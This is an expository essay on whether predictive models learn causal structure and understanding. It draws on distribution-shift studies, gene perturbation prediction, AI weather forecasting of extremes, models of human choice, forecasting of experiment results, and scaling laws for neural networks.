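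The theorem also uses a weak definition of learning. It shows that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, but a gigantic table of correct decisions would contain it too. Richens and Everitt write that robust control requires "understanding", in the sense of having learned such a model. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could accept this sense of understanding, but Strevens could object that someone who has the table still grasps nothing.

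Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) drops the first, so its result covers agents such as a factory robot that moves things about. *General agents contain world models* (Jonathan Richens and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents with goals that take many steps, and shows how to use an agent's choices to recover its predictions about the effects of its actions.

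These results require an agent to do well on every goal or shift in a set. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that it do well on average. His agent bets on how often an action will have a certain result in n attempts, and an observer uses the bets to estimate the probability of that result. The average error of these estimates is at most about

t/√n + r/c,

where r is the agent's average regret, as a fraction of the best possible score, and t and c are constants that depend on how close the bets are. With 10,000 attempts and a regret of 5 per cent, the bound comes to just under 0.09. An agent that faces only one-step goals may need no accurate model at all. Even a perfect score does not guarantee that an observer can work out what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can force an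 agent to make distinctions that its goals never test.

### Causal predictors on real data

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested whether models predict better in new settings if their inputs are limited to causes of the outcome. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several settings, and used published research to classify the inputs. For diabetes, they classed education and past smoking as causes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They classed obesity and diet as "arguably causal", because each can affect diabetes and be affected by it. They trained the diabetes models on some racial groups and tested them on others.

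In all 16 tasks, the models that used every input were the most accurate, within statistical error, in both the original setting and the new one. The accuracy of the causal models, which used only causes of the outcome as inputs, fell at least as much between settings. In seven tasks, the models that used only clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome. In all five tasks where Nastl and Hardt had identified effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy in the new setting.

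Nastl and Hardt also tested methods designed to find stable relations. On the eight tasks with enough data, neither invariant risk minimisation nor any of four similar methods did better than an ordinary model that used the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of the six tasks they tried it on.

Some of the comparisons were lopsided. In two tasks about intensive care, Nastl and Hardt classed only five of 7,491 inputs as clear causes, and a model with so little information would probably do badly whichever five it used. But the broader selection was often nearly complete, with 25 of the 28 inputs for predicting who receives food stamps, and it still gave no advantage. The results also held when they removed causes one at a time and tried 500 random selections of inputs for each task. The exception was a task about whether pupils would answer a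 question correctly, where leaving out the skill the question tested improved accuracy in the new setting, although the skill is clearly a cause.

### How both results can hold

Nastl and Hardt do not claim to have refuted the theory, which supports using only causes as protection against the worst case. In the hospital example, predicting from the dose alone gives an error of 1 whatever happens to the test, while the error of any fixed predictor that uses the test grows without limit as k moves further from 1. A modeller who fears arbitrarily large changes in k should therefore ignore the test, but one who expects k to stay near 1 should use it. Moving from one state or racial group to another may be more like a fall in k from 1 to 0.9. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, the causal inputs did best only when the shift was strong.

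Richens and Everitt also don't recommend using only causes. By their standard, a doctor who relies on the dose alone is far from robust, because she has a regret of 0.8 whenever k is 1 or −1. An agent with low regret for every k would have to use the test and know how the illness affects its result. Their theorem is about agents that have a model of the whole system, including symptoms, and know what has changed. Nastl and Hardt tested predictors that were missing many useful inputs and had no information about the change.

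Another explanation is that the supposed causes did not have a stable relation to the outcome. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines three of the tasks where causal models had done especially badly. Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal many of the inputs whose relation to the outcome changed most, including place of birth and race as predictors of income. For many non-causal inputs, the relation had hardly changed. In simulated data, the causal predictor outperformed the alternative when the relation between the non-causal inputs and the outcome reversed, but did worse than the alternative when nothing shifted.

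They suggest that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified the inputs or lacked data on other causes. Place of birth may affect income through schools, employers and discrimination, all of which differ between states. A mechanism can stay the same while the relation between the outcome and the *measured* causes changes. This defends the theory but does little to help anyone use it, because a modeller has only the measured causes. If she can tell which ones were stable only after seeing data from the new setting, labelling them "causal" hasn't helped her predict. The causal relation itself may also differ between settings, as it did after the vaccine. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes seem to have helped pupils much more in Tennessee than in California.

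The datasets may also lack the changes that would expose a bad predictor. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on shifted data too, across satellite images, wildlife photographs and several other collections. But Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this pattern should disappear in any dataset that properly tests reliance on unstable relations. In the hospital example, higher accuracy at k = 1 goes with higher accuracy at k = 0.9, but not at k = −1. Most of the popular datasets they examined still show the pattern, so those datasets probably contain only milder changes. A later version of the paper recommends looking for data that span a natural intervention, such as a pandemic.

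Averages can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the shifted data for groups of examples on which the models with the highest accuracy on familiar data did worst. Some of these groups made up more than half of the shifted data. A search for failures will turn up some by chance, but groups this large are hard to explain that way. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or with conditions affecting the lining of the lungs.

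Nastl and Hardt themselves point to pneumonia as a problem where causal methods might help. In one well-known set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this relation would predict well in any hospital with the same practice. But if doctors used its predictions to decide whom to send home, they would send home patients with asthma, who would lose the care that had kept them alive. Using the model causes the shift, as a new policy did in Lucas's example, so testing it in more hospitals with the same practice would not reveal the danger.

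A modeller who can collect even a little data after the change can use it to choose between models. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) considers predicting skin cancer from its causes and two symptoms. The new patients have a different skin tone, which affects one of the symptoms, but nobody knows whether it affects the other. Causal knowledge narrows the choice to two models, one that uses the causes alone and one that adds the symptom that may be unaffected. Doctors can then use a few diagnosed patients from the new population to find out which works better.

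For linear models, Kostin and colleagues show that the number of new patients needed is roughly proportional to log(M)/Δ, where M is the number of candidate models and Δ is the difference in error between the best candidate and its rivals. With too few patients, no method can reliably pick the best candidate. In the hospital example, the difference in error between using the dose alone and using both inputs is about 5 when k is −1, but only 0.15 when k is 0.4. Choosing between them when k is 0.4 would therefore take about 30 times as many patients, though a wrong choice would also matter much less.

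In favourable cases, choosing among candidate models already fitted to the original data takes a number of new patients proportional to d, the number of inputs. Fitting a model from scratch to within an error of ε takes a number proportional to d/ε, which is much larger when ε is small. But the candidates must include a good one, and there must be enough original data to fit it. Kostin and colleagues find that causal knowledge helps most when the shift is large, because the candidates' errors then differ more.

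## Tests of predictive models under changed conditions

In the data that Nastl and Hardt used, the new setting was typically another state or another group of people. Researchers in other fields have tested models under more drastic changes. Biologists have tested them on genes that nobody had switched on in the training data, meteorologists have left the worst storms out of a model's training data, psychologists have changed the story in which a task is presented, and economists have used models to predict experimental results that had not yet been published.

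### Switching genes on

Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which are active to different degrees. Biologists can use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to raise or lower one gene's activity, then measure how the others respond. Testing every pair of genes this way would take about 200 million experiments, so a model that could predict the results would save much work. Several groups have built *foundation models* for this purpose, which are large neural networks trained on measurements of millions of cells and then adapted to a particular task.

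Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with some deliberately simple rules. They used an existing experiment in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time, and of 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. One of the simple rules was to predict no change at all. Another was to add up the single effects:

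prediction = level with A raised + level with B raised − normal level.

The levels are logarithms, so if raising gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and raising gene B also doubles it, the rule predicts that raising both will quadruple it. The rule includes no other biology and uses no data on pairs of genes, but all seven models had substantially larger errors than it did.

Adding the effects of two single-gene changes gives the wrong prediction when the genes interact. If a third gene's activity only doubles instead of quadrupling as predicted, biologists call the interaction "buffering", and if it rises eightfold they call it "synergistic". Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a responding gene. None of the deep-learning models was better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change. This baseline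 has some merit because it amounts to predicting buffering wherever the single effects are large, and buffering was about four times as common as synergy. The deep-learning models rarely predicted synergy, and when they did they were usually wrong. For most genes, three of the foundation models gave the same prediction whichever genes the biologists had changed, so they hardly predicted the effects of those changes at all.

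The researchers also tested the models on changes to single genes that had not been changed in the training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of all the training results. The most accurate method was a linear model that described each gene by the effects of changing it in another experiment. In two of the three tests, that experiment used a different type of cell. Training on the much larger collections of undisturbed cells helped only a little. This is what one would expect from the difference between seeing a gene's activity and setting it, since records of undisturbed cells show which genes tend to be active together but not which genes affect which. The comparison isn't a clean test of that explanation, because the other experiments resembled the tests in other ways too.

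Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, but used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. Others have since reported similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, found that a simple method beat the best deep-learning ones. In *Systema*, three well-known models performed about as well as simple averages on ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* covers a related task, predicting how one type of cell will respond to a stimulus from how other types responded.

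Defenders of deep learning have replied that the usual scores measure the wrong thing. Suppose almost any disturbance stresses a cell, so 100 genes rise by one unit whatever the biologists change, and each disturbance also raises 10 genes of its own by one unit. The average of past results gets the 100 right and misses the 10, so its total squared error is about 10. A model that predicts the 10 perfectly but predicts a rise of only 0.6 for the other 100 has an error of 100 × 0.4² = 16. The model scores worse than the average, even though the average gives the same prediction for every disturbance.

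*AmbiModBench* (2026), a benchmark meant to look beyond such shared responses, cites a 2025 paper, *Deep learning-based genetic perturbation models do outperform uninformative baselines on well-calibrated metrics*. *STRAND* (2026) reports a result consistent with that claim. On a score for telling disturbances apart, where guessing gives 5, a linear model scored 5 in every cell type, while the paper's own network scored between 7.1 and 7.2.

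Deep-learning models can still lose to simpler ones under a better scoring method. *The Delta Gap* (2026) scored predictions on the changes in each gene's activity rather than the overall levels, and a simple linear model still did best. The paper also tested a lookup method, which finds the known disturbances most like the new one and uses their effects as the prediction. When the lookup used a deep-learning model's predictions to judge similarity, its answers had a correlation of 0.21 with the true results. When it used the true results instead, the correlation was 0.59. Much of the answer was therefore already in the training data, but the model's predictions were a poor guide to which known disturbances resembled the new one.

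*How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a linear model that also did well when the change was to a new type of cell, outperforming three deep-learning models by combining a description of the cell type with a description of the disturbance. The same paper discusses a test in which a model is given the altered activity and must identify the gene that biologists changed. Models designed to predict effects did little better than chance. The test requires what Hills calls inferring the reason from the result, which a model cannot do if its predictions barely differ from one gene to the next.

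Developers continue to report deep-learning models that beat the simple methods, as in *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) and *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026). The second paper adds, reasonably, that single effects need not add up in general. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that the question is still open and recommends choosing scores to suit the predictions' intended use. For someone who wants to know which genes a drug will affect, the 10 genes matter more than the 100.

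### Storms and heatwaves outside the record

Traditional weather models use the equations of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another, and many now make better forecasts on average than the traditional models. But evacuation planners need forecasts of weather that is rare in those decades of data.

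In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether an AI model could forecast tropical cyclones stronger than any it was trained on. They trained one version of the model FourCastNet on all the weather from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. Then they gave both versions real Category 5 storms from later years. The version trained without strong storms could not forecast these accurately, but it forecast ordinary global weather about as well as the other version, so checking its everyday forecasts would not have revealed the problem.

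Other versions of FourCastNet were trained on data with the strong storms removed from only one ocean region. These versions had some success forecasting Category 5 storms in that region, evidently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. FourCastNet could forecast a familiar kind of storm in a new place, but it could not predict how a stronger storm would behave from the weaker ones in its training data. Someone using the equations of physics can in principle do both, since the same equations govern weak and strong storms.

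A model that is more accurate on average can also be less accurate for cyclones with unusual tracks. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

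Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of record-breaking weather around the world. They found that AI models predicted too few records and that those they did predict were too mild, especially for heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, dispute what this shows about the models.

Most of the earlier tests used AI models that give a single number and are trained to minimise the average squared error. The forecast that does this is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If there is an 80 per cent chance of 34 degrees and a 20 per cent chance of 40, the model should predict 35.2. If the local record is 38, it will not predict a new record, even if it has the probabilities exactly right. A single run of a physics-based model shows one possible future, so it would predict a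 record about one time in five. Comparing the two therefore confuses a difference in the type of forecast with a difference in quality.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared AI models that produce many possible forecasts with the equivalent set of physics-based forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They looked at temperatures over land in 2022 and counted as a record any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and time of day. They also included the European forecasts after a routine statistical correction, which adjusts their average and spread to make up for past errors.

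| Forecasts | Improvement over the physics-based forecasts in predicting whether a record would fall, three days ahead | Records hotter than every possible future in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45 per cent |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14 per cent | 9–16 per cent |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21 per cent | 11–21 per cent |
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 24 per cent | 9–17 per cent |

The AI models did best on the first measure, but the correction alone gave more than half of WeatherNext2's improvement. On the second measure, the correction did as well as either AI model, partly because it forecast too many records. About 72 records occurred for every 100 it forecast, compared with about 97 for WeatherNext2 and 148 for the uncorrected physics-based forecasts.

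These results are good evidence against the claim that AI models inevitably fail on extremes, although they cover only one year and all the forecasts started from the European Centre's own estimate of the current weather. They do not contradict the cyclone result. London broke a British record when it passed 40 degrees in July 2022, but a model could have learned about such days from Spain, whereas the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones had no equivalent to learn from. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent AI models on 178 tropical cyclones and reports that the two in operational use outperformed the European forecasts by a wider margin near cyclones than worldwide. Testing whether these models can extrapolate from weaker storms would require retraining them without the strong ones.

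### Predicting what people will choose

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a model they made by further training Meta's language model Llama on written records of 160 psychology experiments. The records covered over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants. Given a task's instructions and a person's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice. It predicted new participants' choices better than the original Llama did, and in nearly every experiment better than the specialised models psychologists had designed for the task.

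One of the experiments, the "two-step task", shows what it would take to predict people by understanding them. A participant chooses between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. On the planet, the participant picks an alien, who may give them treasure. Suppose the chosen ship goes to the other ship's usual planet and the participant finds treasure there. Someone who repeats whatever worked will take the same ship again, but someone who thinks about how the task works will switch ships, because the other one usually goes to that planet. Most people use a mix of these two strategies.

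Binz and colleagues made three kinds of change. They replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, which changed the cover story but not the task. They changed the structure of another task by giving people three options instead of the two in the training data. They also tested a new domain, logical reasoning. Centaur predicted people's answers better than Llama did in all three cases. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which is critical of the claims about Centaur, gives its average score on the two-step task as 0.51. That corresponds to assigning a probability of about 60 per cent to the choice a person actually made, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

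Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people's choices by following the task. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order always to give the same answer. Centaur did best with the real instructions, but even without them it often predicted choices better than specialised models. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its memory and reported that it could repeat strings of up to 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven.

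People's tendency to repeat their choices could explain much of the first result. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times in a row will probably press it again, and predicting that doesn't require knowing the rules. The misleading instruction is a weaker test than it seems for the same reason. If a record shows a person ignoring an instruction fifty times, the best prediction is that she will ignore it again, and Centaur is meant to predict her behavior rather than follow the instruction. The digit result is harder to explain away, because a psychologist who understood human memory would know that people fail on long strings without having to test them.

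Binz and colleagues partly answer the point about habits. They also had Centaur play whole experiments by itself, with only its own earlier choices to go on. In the two-step task, as *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* acknowledges, Centaur's runs showed the same mixture of strategies as the human participants, ranging from repeating what had worked to taking account of how the ships fly. The critics reply that Centaur contains no explicit mechanism for working out where a ship will go. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, and points out that the same method would fit any sufficiently regular data, whether or not they came from people.

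That objection is sound but limited. Someone who holds the what-if view will want to know which predictions Centaur gets wrong as a result. For instance, one could change how often the ships go astray and see whether Centaur's choices change as people's do. Binz and colleagues also propose a more modest use for Centaur, as a guide to building theories. They looked for choices that Centaur could predict but an existing theory could not, and used them to improve the theory until it predicted about as well as Centaur. Psychologists can use Centaur in this way to see how much there is to explain, but they still have to find the explanation.

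Results for other models that predict behaviour from written descriptions are a reason to make such checks. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, examined statistical models whose input is a language model's numerical summary of a task. Their predictions for new experimental conditions could be very wrong, and sometimes had the relationship backwards. The usual check, testing a model on held-back parts of the original data, did not reveal the problem.

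### Forecasting the results of experiments

A social science experiment typically gives one group of people a treatment and compares them with an untreated group. Predicting the result means answering a what-if question about an intervention. Some forecasts are qualitative, and others also give the size of the effect.

Economists tested how well experts could make such predictions before anyone tried this with language models. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics to forecast how 15 different incentives would affect people's effort at a dull typing task. The average forecast was close to the results and beat 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. As a group, experts did better than non-experts overall but not at ranking the incentives, so their advantage lay in judging the size of the effects.

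People tend to expect effects that are too large. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts from 100 projects, 66 of which had reported results. The average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger but overestimated their size, and specialists in a field were no more accurate than other forecasters. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists often did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that an intervention would have no effect.

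Language models at first showed the same pattern. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants and asked it how various people would respond. The economist Steve Bickley writes in a commentary that its predictions correlated strongly with the results, but the effects it predicted were about twice as big as the real ones. He takes this as a warning that a system can predict people's responses without understanding them.

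The doubling matters even though the correlation is strong. If a treatment raises a score by 3 points and the model predicts 6, it is off by 3, the same error as predicting no effect. A forecaster who ranked every treatment perfectly but doubled every effect would therefore be no better at predicting magnitudes than one who always predicted zero. Halving her forecasts would make them perfect, but she could know that only from earlier experiments, and she would have to assume that the same correction suited the next one. DellaVigna and Vivalt propose shrinking human forecasts in a similar way.

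Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, built a system that predicted the outcomes of 276 economic field experiments with 78 per cent accuracy. It did worst on complex social matters such as ethnicity and ethical dilemmas. Judging the 78 per cent requires knowing how accurate it would have been to predict the most common outcome every time. Ziyan Cui and colleagues replayed 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another.

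A model can also imitate people well and still miss what a treatment does to them. Suppose that, on a seven-point scale, the treated group in an experiment averages 5.2 and the other group 5.0. A simulation in which both groups average 5.1 is within 0.1 of each group's average but shows no effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns against inferring correct effects from realistic answers. Training on experiments does improve the imitation. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, and their best model's answers came 36 per cent closer to people's in studies it had not seen.

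More recent models have done much better at predicting magnitudes. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans that researchers had registered before running their experiments. She tested each model only on results that appeared after its training data ended. For the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 questions from 21 papers. She measured errors in standard deviations, so an error of 0.05 would be half a point on an exam whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

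| Forecast | Median error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| Always zero | – | 0.040 |

The comparison with the average effect is needed because most of the effects were small, so anyone could have had small errors by predicting small numbers. Astra's squared error was about 39 per cent lower than the error from predicting the average effect every time. Its forecasts were only slightly too large. When Vivalt fitted a line to the forecasts and the results, the slope was 0.86, compared with 1 for a forecaster with no tendency to exaggerate. Five of the six models also gave fairly accurate estimates of their own uncertainty. Their ranges were meant to contain 80 per cent of the results and contained between 75 and 83 per cent.

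Some results may have been available to the models in advance, for example in a conference abstract. Vivalt searched for early releases of the results and prompted the models to report any they had memorized. The forecasts were still more accurate than the average effect after she removed the papers the models had predicted best. A bigger limitation is that the studies had detailed plans, which may make them easier to predict. Only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions she drew from the plans matched a published result closely enough to enter the main analysis.

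Vivalt's results weaken the usual argument that language models can rank effects but not judge their size. They also make the dispute about understanding harder to avoid, because the models correctly answered what-if questions about new interventions. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski should count these answers as evidence of some understanding. Strevens could reply that an economist can't learn from a number why the treatment works, and the test did not ask the models to explain it. A useful next step would be to alter a plan, for example by paying people a month later, and see whether the forecast changed as the real result did.

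### What accuracy on familiar data leaves out

In several of these cases, accuracy under familiar conditions was little or no guide to accuracy after a change. The two versions of FourCastNet were equally good at predicting ordinary weather, and the network that researchers trained to predict orbits did so almost perfectly but did worse when they tested it on forces. But the size of a change can be hard to judge from its description. A record temperature in one place may resemble an ordinary day somewhere else, and recasting a task as a story about magic carpets may change nothing important about the task.

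The simple baselines show how much of a prediction requires no knowledge of what is new. If adding up the effects of single genes predicts the effect of a pair better than a large network does, the network's accuracy is no evidence that it has learned how the genes work together. The additive rule involves no understanding of cells either, since it succeeds because most pairs of genes do not interact much. Similarly, Vivalt's baselines did fairly well because most treatments have small effects.

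A test can distinguish a model that understands a system from one that follows these rules only where the two would make different predictions. Interactions are good cases to test, and the models predicted them poorly in both genetics and psychology. Only 0.6 per cent of the measurements on pairs of genes showed synergy, so a model could get every case of synergy wrong and still have a low average error. Predicting which measurements would show synergy would be stronger evidence of understanding than a small reduction in average error, because synergy can't be found by adding up the effects of single genes.

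## Neural networks as a test case

A neural network is a long calculation whose results depend on numbers called *weights*, which training adjusts in small steps to reduce the network's errors. Anyone with full access to a network can read every weight, change any of them and run the calculation again. By contrast, nobody can list every part of a living cell or rerun last July's weather with one thing changed. If a complete description were enough for understanding, anyone with full access to a network would already understand it.

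### A processor with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the same idea on a machine that engineers do understand. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip, mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors and written an exact simulator. Jonas and Kording used this simulator to run the start of three games.

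"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed each transistor in a simulated chip in turn and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games. These transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that only some games need while starting up, but a neuroscientist who got similar results from a brain might suspect that it had a region for Donkey Kong.

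Other methods were misleading in similar ways. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it. Another method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results, but in one game it did not detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

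The removal experiment produced correct answers to 10,530 what-if questions, one for each transistor and game. But all the questions were about three games, so the experiment is a weaker objection than it may seem to the view that understanding a system means being able to answer such questions. Jonas and Kording doubted that their results would carry over to other games. An engineering student who knows that a transistor belongs to an adder, however, can predict that removing it will disrupt any program that needs that adder, including games nobody has tested.

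The simulator is a harder case because its owner can use it to answer questions about new games too. De Regt would disagree with Kuorikoski and Ylikoski about whether the owner understands what it simulates, just as they would disagree about the heating engineer and her software.

### The recipe and the weights

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) proposed that people understand networks best through three things they can write down briefly: the *architecture* (how the parts are connected), the *objective* (what training is meant to improve) and the *learning rule* (how training changes the weights). A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody they knew could say how it distinguished a cat from a dog. Knowing the architecture,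 objective and learning rule lets someone change them to build a network for another task, while having only the weights lets them use the network just for the task it already does.

Lillicrap and Kording expected the weights to stay obscure because much knowledge does not seem to reduce to a few rules. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short list for Go. Knowledge of everyday objects is more like Go. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song is about red ones. No formula generates these facts, so a network that uses them has to store them somehow. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers had not managed to compress networks for a standard photograph-labelling task much below 100,000 numbers.

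This is a good argument against summarising everything a network has learned, but a weaker one against explaining how it works. A dictionary is also hard to compress, yet anyone who knows that its words are in alphabetical order understands how to look one up. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledged that someone might eventually find a compact description of a trained network.

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, give the objective a larger role. They think people find a system intelligible when they grasp how its behaviour depends on whatever is responsible for it, whether that is its parts or the task that shaped it. Their main evidence comes from networks trained only to label photographs. Activity inside these networks predicted the responses of neurons in several visual areas of monkeys' brains as well as or better than models fitted directly to neurons. Untrained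 networks and layers matched to the wrong brain area predicted them less well. Cao and Yamins conclude that recognising objects is so difficult that any system of roughly this kind must do it in a similar way. If so, the task explains why the visual areas respond as they do.

Cao and Yamins generalise this into the *contravariance principle*. If task A is harder than task B in the sense that every system that can do A can also do B, then A has fewer possible solutions. The principle favours training models on harder tasks, which is surprising because scientists usually begin with simplified ones. A network that learns only to tell two shapes apart on a grey background could do so in many ways, so Cao and Yamins would expect it to resemble a brain less than a network trained on photographs does. Researchers can test this qualitative prediction about a design change.

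However, a harder task can have fewer solutions without those solutions being more alike. If ten kinds of network can do the easy task and only two of them can do the hard one, those two may be the least similar of the ten. The orbit networks that Liu and colleagues trained all learned the same task, but one used a method more like Kepler's and another a method more like Newton's. Cao and Yamins accept that the principle is a heuristic, and that some features of brains may be accidents of evolution that no task explains.

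### Changing the size and the settings

If a recipe provides understanding, people who know it should be able to predict what happens when they change it. They can do this best for a network's size. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula for the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

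N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. DeepMind's largest model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.690 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would need a similar amount of computation. Its predicted loss is 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. Hoffmann and colleagues built this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher on most of their tests.

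Formulas of this kind are called *scaling laws*. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had used an earlier one to conclude that someone with ten times as much computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. They thought the earlier study was wrong partly because it used the same training schedule for all its models, regardless of the amount of text. Like the record-keeper's 20-degree rule, its results depended on something that had not varied in the data.

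OpenAI later forecast the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. Particular abilities were harder to forecast. On a test of whether models judge a past bet by its odds instead of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The loss is an average over a lot of text, so a coarse forecast can get it right and still miss a sudden change in one skill.

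People can also predict how to train a large network by experimenting on a small one. Training a network requires choosing *hyperparameters*, settings such as the *learning rate*, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. Trying many learning rates on a large model would be extremely expensive, but the best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a unit in a network adds up signals of strength 1 from 1,000 other units, and one training step raises each connection by 0.001. The unit's total rises by 1. In a network twice as wide, the same step changes 2,000 connections and raises the total by 2, so the learning rate must be halved to keep the effect the same. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out rules like this for all the parts of a network. In 2022 they reported tuning a model with 40 million weights and using the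 same settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results for a version of GPT-3 of the same size, and tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as the full training run.

This success relies more on understanding the mechanism than the scaling laws do. The mathematics of very wide networks implies how the best learning rates should change, so nobody needed to train a series of large models and fit a curve to their best rates. But the mathematics strictly describes networks of infinite width, and it does not fully explain why the method works so well for real ones.

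### A mechanics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that results like these are the beginnings of a theory, which the paper calls *learning mechanics*. Researchers already know the exact rule by which each training step changes the weights. The difficulty is that billions of weights affect one another, much as molecules in a gas do. Simon and colleagues therefore want a theory of averages and other aggregates, such as the loss, rather than individual weights.

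They also insist that its predictions be numerical, writing that "No mechanics is a qualitative science". Meehl's complaint about psychology suggests why. Almost any theory of learning implies that a bigger model trained on more data will have a lower loss, but a theory that implies a specific loss, such as 1.936, can easily be wrong.

One of their examples is a prediction about how sharply the loss curves. Imagine the loss as a valley, with training as a series of steps towards the bottom. Across the valley's most sharply curved direction, let the loss be ½sx², where x is the distance from the bottom and s is the *sharpness*. A step with learning rate η changes x to

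(1 − ηs) × x.

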